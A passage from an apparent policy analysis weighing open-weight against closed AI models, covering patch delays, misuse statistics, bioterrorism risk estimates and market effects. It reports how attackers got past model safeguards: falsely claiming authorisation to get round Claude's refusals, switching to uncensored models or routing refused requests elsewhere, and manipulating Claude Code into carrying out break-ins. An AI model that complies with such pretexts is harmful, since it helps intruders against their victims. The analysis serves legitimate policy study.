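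Installing a fix too quickly is also risky, because an update can break a working system. Suppose a hospital installs 100 updates a year without testing them, and one in 200 causes an outage. It can expect one outage every two years, or five if software makers release five times as many updates. Testing each update for a week might prevent most of these outages, but would leave every flaw open for another week. AI-written fixes may need more testing. The Hacker News cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that such fixes can introduce new security problems.

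This is hardest for small organisations. A large bank in Glasswing can search its own systems for flaws, while a small bank without access has to hear about them from others. Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has since relaxed the rule, and that large American banks pass findings on to community and regional banks that lack access.

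Much of the available help also suits organisations that are already coping. Anthropic's guide to its new scanning service, *OSS Scanner* (2026), says the service is meant for projects that can keep up with the serious reports they already get. SecurityWeek describes a further $35 million for groups that help maintainers, but it comes as credits for using Claude. Those credits can pay for a model to draft a fix, but not for a volunteer to take a week off work to review it.

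If repair and installation are the slowest steps, both sides' claims about access are somewhat weaker. Publishing weights gives small defenders a tool for finding flaws, but they may have no time to act on what it finds. Withholding weights gives defenders extra months, during which most known flaws in open-source software stay unfixed. Models could change this by doing more of the repair work. In the opening example, a model that raised the repair rate from 10 to 25 flaws a week would be far more useful to the company.

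### Comparing organisations before and after access

A study could follow organisations that use an open-weight model, others that use a closed model through a vetted programme, and others that use neither. For every serious flaw, each organisation would record when someone found it, when a fix was ready, and when half and then 90% of the affected machines had the fix. It would do this for six months before getting access and six months after.

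The group without a model is necessary because repair times may change for everyone. The following figures are invented.

| Group | Median days from finding a flaw to 90% installation, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 80 | 58 | −22 |
| Closed model, vetted access | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Neither | 80 | 75 | −5 |

Here the open-weight model saves 17 days beyond the general improvement and the closed model saves 15. The two-day difference would suggest that vetted access works nearly as well as open weights for those who have it. The researchers would also need to report how many applicants the closed programme turned away and how long the others waited. If half of all small organisations never got access, the average for those that did would leave out most of the advantage of open weights.

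Measuring only how quickly organisations fix flaws could be misleading, because a model that finds thousands of extra flaws might lengthen the queue even as staff fix more each week. The study should therefore also count the serious flaws each organisation fixes and those still open after 90 days, including any not fixed by the end of the study.

The biggest difficulty is that organisations choose their own tools, and those that adopt a new model early probably patch quickly anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI could solve this for the closed group whenever they have more qualified applicants than places, by admitting some at random and the rest six months later. Nobody can ration a published model like this, but a funder could offer randomly chosen hospitals or small software projects the hardware and staff to run one. If neither kind of model shortened the time taken to install patches or increased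 the number of flaws fixed, money would be better spent on paying maintainers than on expanding access.

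## How often models are misused, and which ones

Trials and benchmarks measure what attackers could do with a model. The damage also depends on how often people use models to do harm and which models they choose. The most useful figure would be a base rate for each type of model, meaning the number of harmful incidents per year divided by how much people use that type. If open-weight models handled 20% of all AI work but were used in 50% of AI-assisted attacks, they would be involved in four times as many attacks per unit of work as closed models.

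Nobody can currently calculate the rate at which models are misused. Developers of closed models know how many requests they answer, but people who download a model don't report how much they use it or for what. Even the number of incidents depends on what counts as one, since a propaganda website that nobody reads is misuse but may do no harm.

### Who can see what

A developer can search its own service for misuse, ban the accounts and publish the case. Nobody can monitor a model on a criminal's own server in the same way, so published cases probably over-represent closed models. The invented figures below show how large this bias would be if investigators identified the model in half of the attacks that use a closed model, but only one in twenty of those that use an open-weight model.

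| | Closed models | Open-weight models | Closed models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: all attacks | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Year 1: attacks with an identified model | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Year 2: all attacks, after many attackers switch | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Year 2: attacks with an identified model | 20 | 8 | 71% |

In the second year, attackers used open-weight models four times as often as closed ones, yet closed models still accounted for most identified cases. The fall in closed models' share of those cases, from 91% to 71%, is more informative than either percentage alone, provided that investigators have not become better or worse at identifying models.

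Evidence from attackers' own computers is less biased, but still has some bias. *Keep going bro you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, is based on chat logs and files that attackers accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these attackers used mostly closed models. But many of the logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, tools that people mostly use with closed models and that record every prompt. An attacker who typed the same requests into an open-weight model without such a tool might leave no record.

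One attacker in the collection did switch models. He had built an agent to break into small apps on the messaging service Telegram, and when the first model refused to help, he turned to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. The agent copied one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. The second model was presumably open-weight, since developers of closed models rarely sell uncensored ones.

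### What developers publish

The most detailed account from a developer is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from hacking and fraud to biology and conventional weapons. In one case, Russian spies had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malware and rebuild it until the products no longer could. In another, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters started from one stolen developer credential and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates continuously searched for flaws in network equipment and made more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month.

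Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, and asks how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it. This is a looser standard than a randomised trial's, because nobody can observe the same attacker working without Claude. Because the baseline is no AI at all, the result also can't show whether the attacker would have done just as well with an open-weight model, which is the comparison that matters for marginal risk.

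The cases don't show how often models are misused either, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and writes that they "aren't typical misuse". Some did little damage. For example, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted hardly any readers. The five biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One used two of the company's weakest models to plan bird flu experiments, because its filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimated that the models gave mainly clerical help.

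Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards could explain this, but Mythos was also available to few people, and Fable was on sale for only part of the period. The finding would be easier to interpret if Anthropic published the number of confirmed cases per million requests for each model.

OpenAI also publishes cases, and its recent reports concern propaganda. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians set up a fake research organisation in Latin America, but that much of what it published was original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. It is reasonable to count this as an AI incident, but not to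 attribute all of its effects to ChatGPT. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access* (2026) draws on misuse of Gemini and on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated, so its evidence isn't limited to Google's own service. The group's latest report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), describes attackers moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several agents work together. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that both state groups and criminals are increasingly adopting such tools.

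Investigations like these can sometimes identify an open-weight model. In November 2025 Google described at least five families of malware that use a language model, some of them while running. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* lists Gemini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder among the models they used. Such malware has to contain instructions for reaching its model, so anyone who captures the code can identify the model. An attacker who uses a model only to prepare the attack leaves no such trace on the victim's machines.

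### Three attacks and the models behind them

Three well-known attacks show how much the evidence about the model can differ.

| Attack | Evidence about the model | Model | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, September 2025 | Anthropic's records of its own service | Claude, through Claude Code | That a Chinese state group was responsible |
| One hacker's break-ins at 14 or more companies, reported June 2026 | More than 1,000 recovered sessions | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | That an open-weight model would have done as well |
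| Attack on Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Analysis of the attack and its tools | Unclear, since the named components are agent software | That the model was open-weight, and that the attackers were Chinese |

In the first case, the attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attempting the break-ins itself. Anthropic says they succeeded against a small number of targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company is certain which model they used because the requests passed through its own computers. It also has high confidence that a Chinese state group was responsible, but that is a judgement.

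The second case came to light because the hacker carelessly copied his AI agents onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner found them and gave everything to the research group OALABS. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he often typed only vague instructions such as "recon this" and let Claude work out the rest. Claude flagged a violation of its rules nine times, and OpenAI's Codex did so once. He usually got past these refusals by claiming the work was authorised. Many came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, and the logs contain no proof that he ever made any.

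The Lawfare commentary *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that this hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6. That is plausible, since his targets did not require a frontier model, but nobody has reported testing it. Researchers could test it by building copies of the systems he attacked and giving Qwen 3.6 his original prompts. If it broke into most of them, open-weight models of that quality would give such a hacker a real alternative to Claude. They would add little to what he could already do, however, because the closed models' safeguards had hardly hindered him.

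In the attack on Taiwan, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days, according to findings from the Israeli company Dream reported in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* explains that the attackers combined two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and could run up to eight agents at once.

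Both projects are agent software, which gives a language model tools, a memory and a list of tasks. It can use either an open-weight or a closed model. Anthropic found several attackers using public hacking frameworks such as PentAGI with Claude, and the Telegram attacker ran OpenClaw with two different models. The attack on Taiwan therefore shows what attackers can do with free agent software, but it is not evidence about open-weight models until someone identifies the model the attackers used.

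Other details are also uncertain. Some experts called the attack fully autonomous, while Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. The ministry said the attack came from overseas but did not name a country. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* notes that the attackers' messages were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry also said the affected agencies had "handled" the incident, which does not establish how much harm the attack did.

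### Has monitoring kept attackers off closed models?

Shortly after Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Saxe argued that the risk of exposure had helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents. In his account, attackers could open fake accounts and get a closed model to help them, but the developer logged everything, so a later investigation could reveal their methods and targets. He thought GLM-5.2 had freed them from this risk. If he is right, attackers should have made little use of closed agents before June and then moved to open-weight models, and a black market in private access to those models should have appeared.

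The evidence from before June doesn't fit the first prediction well. From December 2025 onwards, Anthropic found spies, extortionists and a political hacker running large campaigns on Claude, and it writes that autonomous methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. But Saxe's claim is weaker than "attackers stayed away", and many more might have used Claude if nobody had been watching. He was certainly right that logs expose attackers, since Anthropic could describe these campaigns in detail only because it had logs of them.

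Attackers also steal API keys, the credentials that give a customer's software access to a model, which lets them reduce the risk without changing models. The victim pays the bill, and the activity appears under the victim's name. The political hacker, who got into at least 14 of 42 targets, worked for a month using only stolen keys. The developer still receives the prompts, but tracing them to a person is much harder.

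A black market has appeared, and its best-documented part sells access to closed models. Anthropic describes brokers who supply stolen keys to unauthorised resellers. One group advertised cheap Claude access, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials to resell. If criminals pay for Claude and others find it worth counterfeiting, many criminals must still prefer a closed model despite the monitoring.

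There are some signs of the move Saxe predicted. The Telegram attacker switched models after a refusal. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform serving virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable automatically sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. But its operator returned to Claude within days of a ban. Both examples suggest that people switch when a refusal stops them and otherwise stay with the model that works best. They are weaker evidence that monitoring alone drives people away.

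The period after June is too short and too poorly observed to settle the matter. Axios published its account of the Talos findings seven weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, but many of the logs could be older than the model. Anthropic's cases run until August but don't show whether misuse of Claude rose or fell after 16 June. A lack of visible attacks with GLM-5.2 could also mean that attackers hid them successfully. A sustained fall in misuse of closed models while AI-assisted attacks rose overall would be much better evidence for Saxe's claim.

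### A harm that leaves a product behind

Open models' share of misuse is easier to measure for abusive images than for hacking, because investigators can examine the images and the forums where people trade them. For example, Thiel and colleagues found that most of the photorealistic computer-generated images of child sexual abuse in their study came from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model.

Offenders made most of the photorealistic AI images with Stable Diffusion, an open model, but such images were still less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums. The study dates from the early years of image generators, so AI's share is probably higher now.

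Offenders had a reason to choose an open model, since the main closed image generators at the time blocked sexual content. Hackers have had less reason, because closed models are better at hacking and often comply when a user falsely claims to be authorised. This suggests that open-weight models will account for a large share of misuse where closed models reliably refuse and open ones are capable enough for the task. Closed models with weak safeguards can also contribute to image abuse. Early in 2026, for example, users of xAI's Grok made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people.

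### Estimating a catastrophe that has not happened

Counting cases is no use for an event that has never occurred. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the nonprofit GovAI, instead divides one such event into stages. The event is an epidemic that an individual or very small group starts with a virus they have made. For each group of people who might do this, the model multiplies:

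> Expected deaths per year = A × L × (1 − O) × R × E × D

A is the number of people in the group, L is the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, and O is the share who would be caught or stopped. R is the share of the rest who would try in a given year, E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti took the values from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists.

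The second scenario in the table assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it helps produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory.

| Parameter | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus, without such AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
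| L: with it | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| O: caught or stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: would try each year, per million, without such AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| R: with it | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

E is about 20% and D about 2.5 million in both scenarios. With such AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people find new viruses with epidemic potential, expected deaths would be 50,000 a year. Righetti ran the model many times with values drawn from a range for each parameter, so multiplying the rounded figures in the table does not reproduce these results. For the scenario with such AI, multiplying them gives more than four times as many expected deaths as Righetti reports.

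These figures are averages over many years in which almost certainly nothing happens and a rare year in which millions might die. They are also very uncertain, because multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of six independent estimates could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 3⁶ = 729 in the worst case, and by about 15 in a more typical bad case where some errors cancel. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance without such AI runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70, and the range for expected deaths runs from 146 to 35,000, a factor of 240.

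The increase is more certain than the level because A, O, E and D are the same in both scenarios, so an error in any of them affects both results in much the same way. The sevenfold rise in the chance of an epidemic depends almost entirely on L and R. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave a similar median increase, from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. They had Righetti's own figures in front of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

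Experiments can measure L more directly than the other parameters. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of novices without models completed the core laboratory tasks. A slightly smaller share of those with models did, but the confidence interval extended to a rate 2.6 times as high as without models, which would be a rise of nearly 11 percentage points. The trial therefore could not quite rule out the 10-point increase in Righetti's scenario. Its tasks were also safe substitutes that covered only part of the work. No experiment can measure R, because it depends on how many capable people want to cause an epidemic.

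The historical record is only a rough check. In a 2022 analysis that Righetti cites, Tin and colleagues counted 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, or about two every three years. The attacks killed nine people in total, and none started an epidemic. Fifty years without such an epidemic would be 93% likely if the yearly chance of one were 0.15%, and 61% likely if it were 1%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so the record barely favours the lower figure. It is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, which would make fifty years without an epidemic about 0.5% likely.

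The model covers AI as a whole and assumes no further protective measures. Applying it to open weights requires estimating how much of the increase would have been prevented by safeguards on closed models, and for how long. Suppose they would have blocked half of it, and that another developer would publish an equally capable model two months later. One release would then account for 12,000 × 0.5 × 2/12 = 1,000 expected deaths. If the safeguards on closed models blocked nothing, the release would account for no expected deaths, no matter how dangerous AI in general had become.

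### Records that would give a rate

The simplest improvement would be for companies and governments to name the model in every report of an AI-assisted attack and say how they identified it. A developer's logs, files from the attacker's machine and a guess from the style of the code are very different kinds of evidence. Reports should also record when the model is unknown, because leaving those cases out can reverse the result. Suppose investigators examine 200 attacks and find a closed model in 60 and an open-weight model in 20, but cannot identify the model in the other 120. Open-weight models make up 25% of the identified cases, but their true share of all 200 could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

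Better forensic work could narrow that range. Investigators who seize a server can look for model files, agent software settings and API keys. They should choose which attacks to examine at random, since cases discovered through a hacker's carelessness probably overrepresent beginners. Closed developers could publish how many accounts they ban for confirmed misuse each month, along with the total number of requests. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers could publish the same figures, which would cover at least part of the use that is now invisible.

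Criminal markets are a third source of evidence. Every few months, researchers could buy access to a random sample of the AI services sold there. Sellers lie about which models they supply, so researchers would have to identify them by asking questions that different models answer in recognisably different ways. If Saxe is right, the share of these services that run on open-weight models should rise within months of each major open-weight release, and the price of stolen keys for closed models should fall. If that price does not fall after several such releases, the monitoring of closed models was never much of a deterrent.

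## Whether openness delivers the benefits claimed for it

The benefits of publishing weights, like the harms, should count only if they would not have happened anyway. If a law firm halves its AI bill with an open-weight model but could have halved it with a cheap closed one, publication did not cause the saving. The main benefits that advocates of open weights claim, apart from better defence, are lower prices, more research, independence from suppliers and less concentrated power.

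### Prices and competition

In the simulated networks that AISI uses to test hacking, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI calculated these figures from developers' advertised prices in July 2026. V4-Pro may cost more now, because DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold on 16 August, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

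Comparing open models with Anthropic's Opus favors the open ones, because Opus is an expensive closed model. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports how models performed on the data company Databricks' own programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Opus 5.5 each solved 89.1% of them, but Opus cost about 32 times as much per task. Both are closed, so a customer could save a great deal by switching from Opus to Luna, without using open weights. The open models GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 did slightly better, at 93.1%.

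Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of savings. They studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, and looked for customers who had paid for a closed model when an open one cost less and scored higher. Moving all these customers to the better open model would have saved about 70% of total spending, or $24.8 billion in 2025 if the rest of the market resembled OpenRouter.

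That figure measures savings that customers did not make. It extrapolates from under 1% of the market and, as Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle and Yue also did the reverse calculation, which is more useful for judging what publication has delivered. They found that existing users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more if they had used closed ones.

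People use open models much more now, though estimates of how much vary widely. Vercel and OpenRouter both run gateways that connect software to many models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July, and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) gives the figure for August. The investor Tomasz Tunguz analysed OpenRouter's more recent traffic. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) covers businesses and draws partly on a survey of 400 American decision-makers.

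| Where | When | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | About 20% | Under 5% |
| OpenRouter | Mid-2026 | 69% | |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | |
| Databricks | Early November 2026 | 31% | |
| Businesses (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

Gateways attract customers who like to switch models, which probably raises the open share. The Databricks figure covers only models the company hosts itself. None of the sources can count use on people's own machines. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise".

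The growth makes the saving larger than it was in 2025. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Menlo findings, says customers use about 2,900 trillion open-model tokens a month, at an average price of $0.13 per million, compared with $0.70 for closed models. At that difference of $0.57 per million, buying the same tokens from closed models would cost $1.65 billion more a month, or about $20 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high, because many customers would have used fewer tokens or chosen a cheap closed model. If they could have found a good enough closed model at $0.20 per million, the saving would be only $2.4 billion a year.

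Neither calculation includes any effect on closed developers' prices. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models don't need to win market share to set the price. In Databricks' data, the open share stopped growing in September, at about a third, while OpenAI was making large price cuts. This is consistent with OpenAI responding to open competitors, but Le Monde Informatique cautions that it does not establish the cause.

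Vercel's July data suggest that any such pressure is weak at the top of the market. The average price per token fell by 13.6%, entirely because customers moved to cheaper models. Anthropic still took 65% of spending that month, even as its tokens went from 3.4 to 4.4 times the average price of other companies' tokens.

Economists could separate the effect of open competition from the general fall in prices by tracking the prices of closed models for three months after an open-weight model first matches them on some kind of work. If those prices fell faster than the prices of closed models of the same age that no open model had matched, releasing open weights would be lowering prices even for people who never use an open model.

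### Research that needs the weights

The evidence on research is better. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed 516 papers that name one of eight families of open models in the title or abstract, taking the most cited first. In 242 of them, researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. About two thirds of these 242 papers involved fine-tuning, and 27% involved examining a model's internal workings, which is central to interpretability research and to some work on safety. One team in Singapore, for instance, identified a few layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical to safety and edited them to resist jailbreaks. The review also covered 135 papers that used closed models, and in nearly all of those the researchers only sent prompts and studied the answers.

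The sample favours well-known papers that name a model prominently, and it excludes papers that only prompted an open model, so these numbers do not show that half of AI research needs weights. The sample also does not count safety papers separately.

Supervised access, in which approved researchers inspect and modify a closed model on the developer's own machines, could replace some of this. Miller and colleagues accept that such access is possible in theory, but the services they examined offered much less. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted at most 512 megabytes of data, reported three measures of progress, and gave no view of the model's internals. Developers have commercial reasons to limit access, since deeper access could expose trade secrets. Some experiments, such as measuring how well a compressed model runs on a phone, cannot be done on a developer's machines. A developer could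 also refuse access to its critics or retire the model before anyone repeats the work.

The size of the models in the study limits the research argument more seriously. Most had between 7 and 70 billion weights, and GLM-5.3 has more than ten times as many as the largest of those. Most of this research could continue under a rule like Amodei's, which would exempt weaker models from testing, so the case for publishing the weights of the most capable models has to rest on research that can't be done on smaller ones. Casper and colleagues give one example, safety work on DeepSeek's R1, and AISI says that some of its Model Transparency team's research requires weights, but nobody seems to have counted how much other such research there is.

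A trial could show how far supervised access could replace open weights in research. A closed developer would give independent researchers supervised access to a recent model, and they would try to repeat 50 experiments drawn at random from the 242 papers. The research case for publishing frontier weights would be weak if they completed 45 without long delays. It would be strong if they completed only 20, at least until developers offered better access.

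### Who can run the largest models

Researchers with little computing power often choose small models because they can run them on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs). The largest open models need far more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz. At two bytes each, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes, and a computer has to hold most of that in fast memory to answer at a useful speed.

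Compression allows Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, to run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, Patience reports. But the model must also run fast enough to be useful. If this setup handled 20 tokens a second, a run of 100 million tokens like AISI's would take 58 days. The real time would be shorter, because computers read text faster than they write it, but two desktops would still be better suited to one user who can wait than to a company with a thousand employees or a criminal running a hundred agents.

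People can also choose a smaller model and accept worse results. On Artificial Analysis's index, Mozilla puts the best model that fits on one server 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one GPU 23 points below. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the frontier within a year or less.

Most users avoid the price of hardware by paying a hosting company. Almost any business or criminal could afford the $46 that AISI estimates for a long run with GLM-5.2. However, the host can see requests and refuse them. The price of hardware is therefore a barrier mainly to people who need privacy, such as a hospital with patient records or an attacker who fears exposure.

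Hardware may also explain why some developers try open models and then drop them. In a survey of about 1,400 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, at 27%. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames poor tools more than cost, because large companies did no better with open models than small companies did. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so its admission that open models are harder to deploy deserves some weight.

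### Protection from being cut off

Downloaded models kept working when an order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models and every other company's models, so it is less clear how much protection they needed.

On Vercel's gateway, Fable 5's daily volume went back almost exactly to its earlier level after the model returned on 1 July, but nine in ten of the teams using it had not used it before. The Stimson Center dates the launch to 9 June, three days before the order, so few teams had had time to build anything on the model. The change in users is therefore weak evidence that the first customers had learned not to rely on it. The recovery in volume suggests that the withdrawal did not scare off customers in general.

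Many firms protect themselves by using several suppliers. Among Databricks' customers, the share that had used only one supplier fell from 64% in July to 28% by 2 November. The drop overstates the change, since a company that tried a second supplier once counts as having two. Using several American suppliers would do little to help a foreign company if the US government restricted them all. Downloaded weights have a clear advantage in that case.

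People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using it, but they would get no successors if open developers stopped publishing. If AI models kept improving at hacking at the rate Lyptus Research measured, a copy that matched the best models at that point would, a year later, manage hacking tasks only about a quarter as long as the best new models could.

The future supply of open models depends heavily on China. Chinese models account for 89% of what American businesses spend on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi models alone account for 61%, 观察者网 reports. An American company that switches from Anthropic to Kimi is no longer bound by Anthropic's terms of service, but it relies on Moonshot choosing to publish the next version. Hardware is another dependency, since nearly all AI computing power comes from chips made by one manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index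 Report 2026* (2026).

Few organisations use the full independence that open weights allow. Only 10% of AI developers in the Menlo report further train models for their own purposes, and 91% of those rely on an outside partner to do it. A public consortium in Switzerland went much further by training a national model on public supercomputers and publishing the data and code as well as the weights.

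Governments and firms could measure their independence by blocking every AI service outside their control for one month and recording how much of their usual work they still completed. Comparing organisations that run open weights themselves, those that rent them from a host and those with several closed suppliers would show how much open weights add to that independence. The test should include blocking foreign hosts, because an organisation that rents GLM-5.3 from an American company could lose access to it much as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5.

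### Concentration of the market

Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Menlo Ventures estimates that over the past year, Anthropic's share of business spending on access to models through APIs rose from 40% to 55%, OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. The three companies' contribution to the score rose from 2,770 to 4,067, even though open models' share of use rose from 11% to 19%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures need checking, but Vercel's data also show Anthropic receiving most of the spending.

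The market for programming tools has also become more concentrated. Sales of the large laboratories' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while everyone else's sales grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion, so the laboratories' share rose from about 23% to 71%. But open weights helped some independent companies compete. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built on a Chinese open model instead of training one from scratch.

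Market shares by token volume differ from those by spending. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. These rapid changes suggest that newcomers can easily win customers in the cheap part of the market. There are also more capable developers than the spending figures suggest. On 1 September, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open.

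Spending on open models is about as concentrated as spending in the whole market. The shares that 观察者网 reports for Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and Llama give a concentration score of about 4,100. But a large share gives Kimi's developer, Moonshot, less power than it would give a closed developer, because other companies can host Kimi and charge less than Moonshot does. Moonshot still decides what Kimi learns in training and whether to publish the next model.

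These trends do not show the effect of publishing models, since spending might have become even more concentrated without it. They do contradict the simple prediction that more use of open models will leave the leading companies with a smaller share of spending. Market shares cannot test the separate claim that having many owners of capable models would stop a government or company from gaining lasting political power.

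A better test of the economic claim would trace where new competitors come from. Each year, researchers could list the companies whose models are within six months of the best, and the largest sellers of AI products, and record which ones started from someone else's published weights. If many did, and said they could not have afforded to train their own models, publishing weights would be creating competitors. If nearly all trained their models from scratch, withholding weights would reduce competition less, though the newcomers might still have learned from papers published with other companies' models.

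## What forecasts and the months since GLM-5.3 can show

Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026 was something like an experiment. It let anyone with the hardware run a model that good at building exploits without a developer watching, which only a few companies could do before. If publishing such weights greatly helps attackers, attacks should have become more frequent or more damaging in the months that followed.

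GLM-5.3 was capable enough to make the experiment informative. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2, in figures reproduced by KIberblick, though the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's simulations, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

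### Lambert's prediction

On 6 October, 39 days after the release, Nathan Lambert published *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that led people to call Mythos Preview a new class of weapon, and that little had visibly changed. He thought that if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, the world would still have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no new kind of danger. In his view, opponents of open weights were "set up to be wrong", having in effect made the falsifiable prediction that current open models would do unprecedented harm by crippling digital infrastructure.

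His prediction specifies a kind of harm and a rough threshold, but it includes no comparison, and without a date, a quiet September could not refute it. The warnings he was answering are even less specific. He collected some of them later that month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout could be severe if such capabilities spread.

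Both warnings date from April, when most defenders had not yet used such a model. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. A quiet autumn could therefore mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked. Comparing repaired projects with unrepaired ones is a way to tell these explanations apart. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox by then, but maintainers of open-source projects had released fixes for only 421 of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. If attackers also left the unrepaired projects alone, the head start can't be the main reason for the quiet, and Lambert's explanation becomes more plausible.

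### Black October

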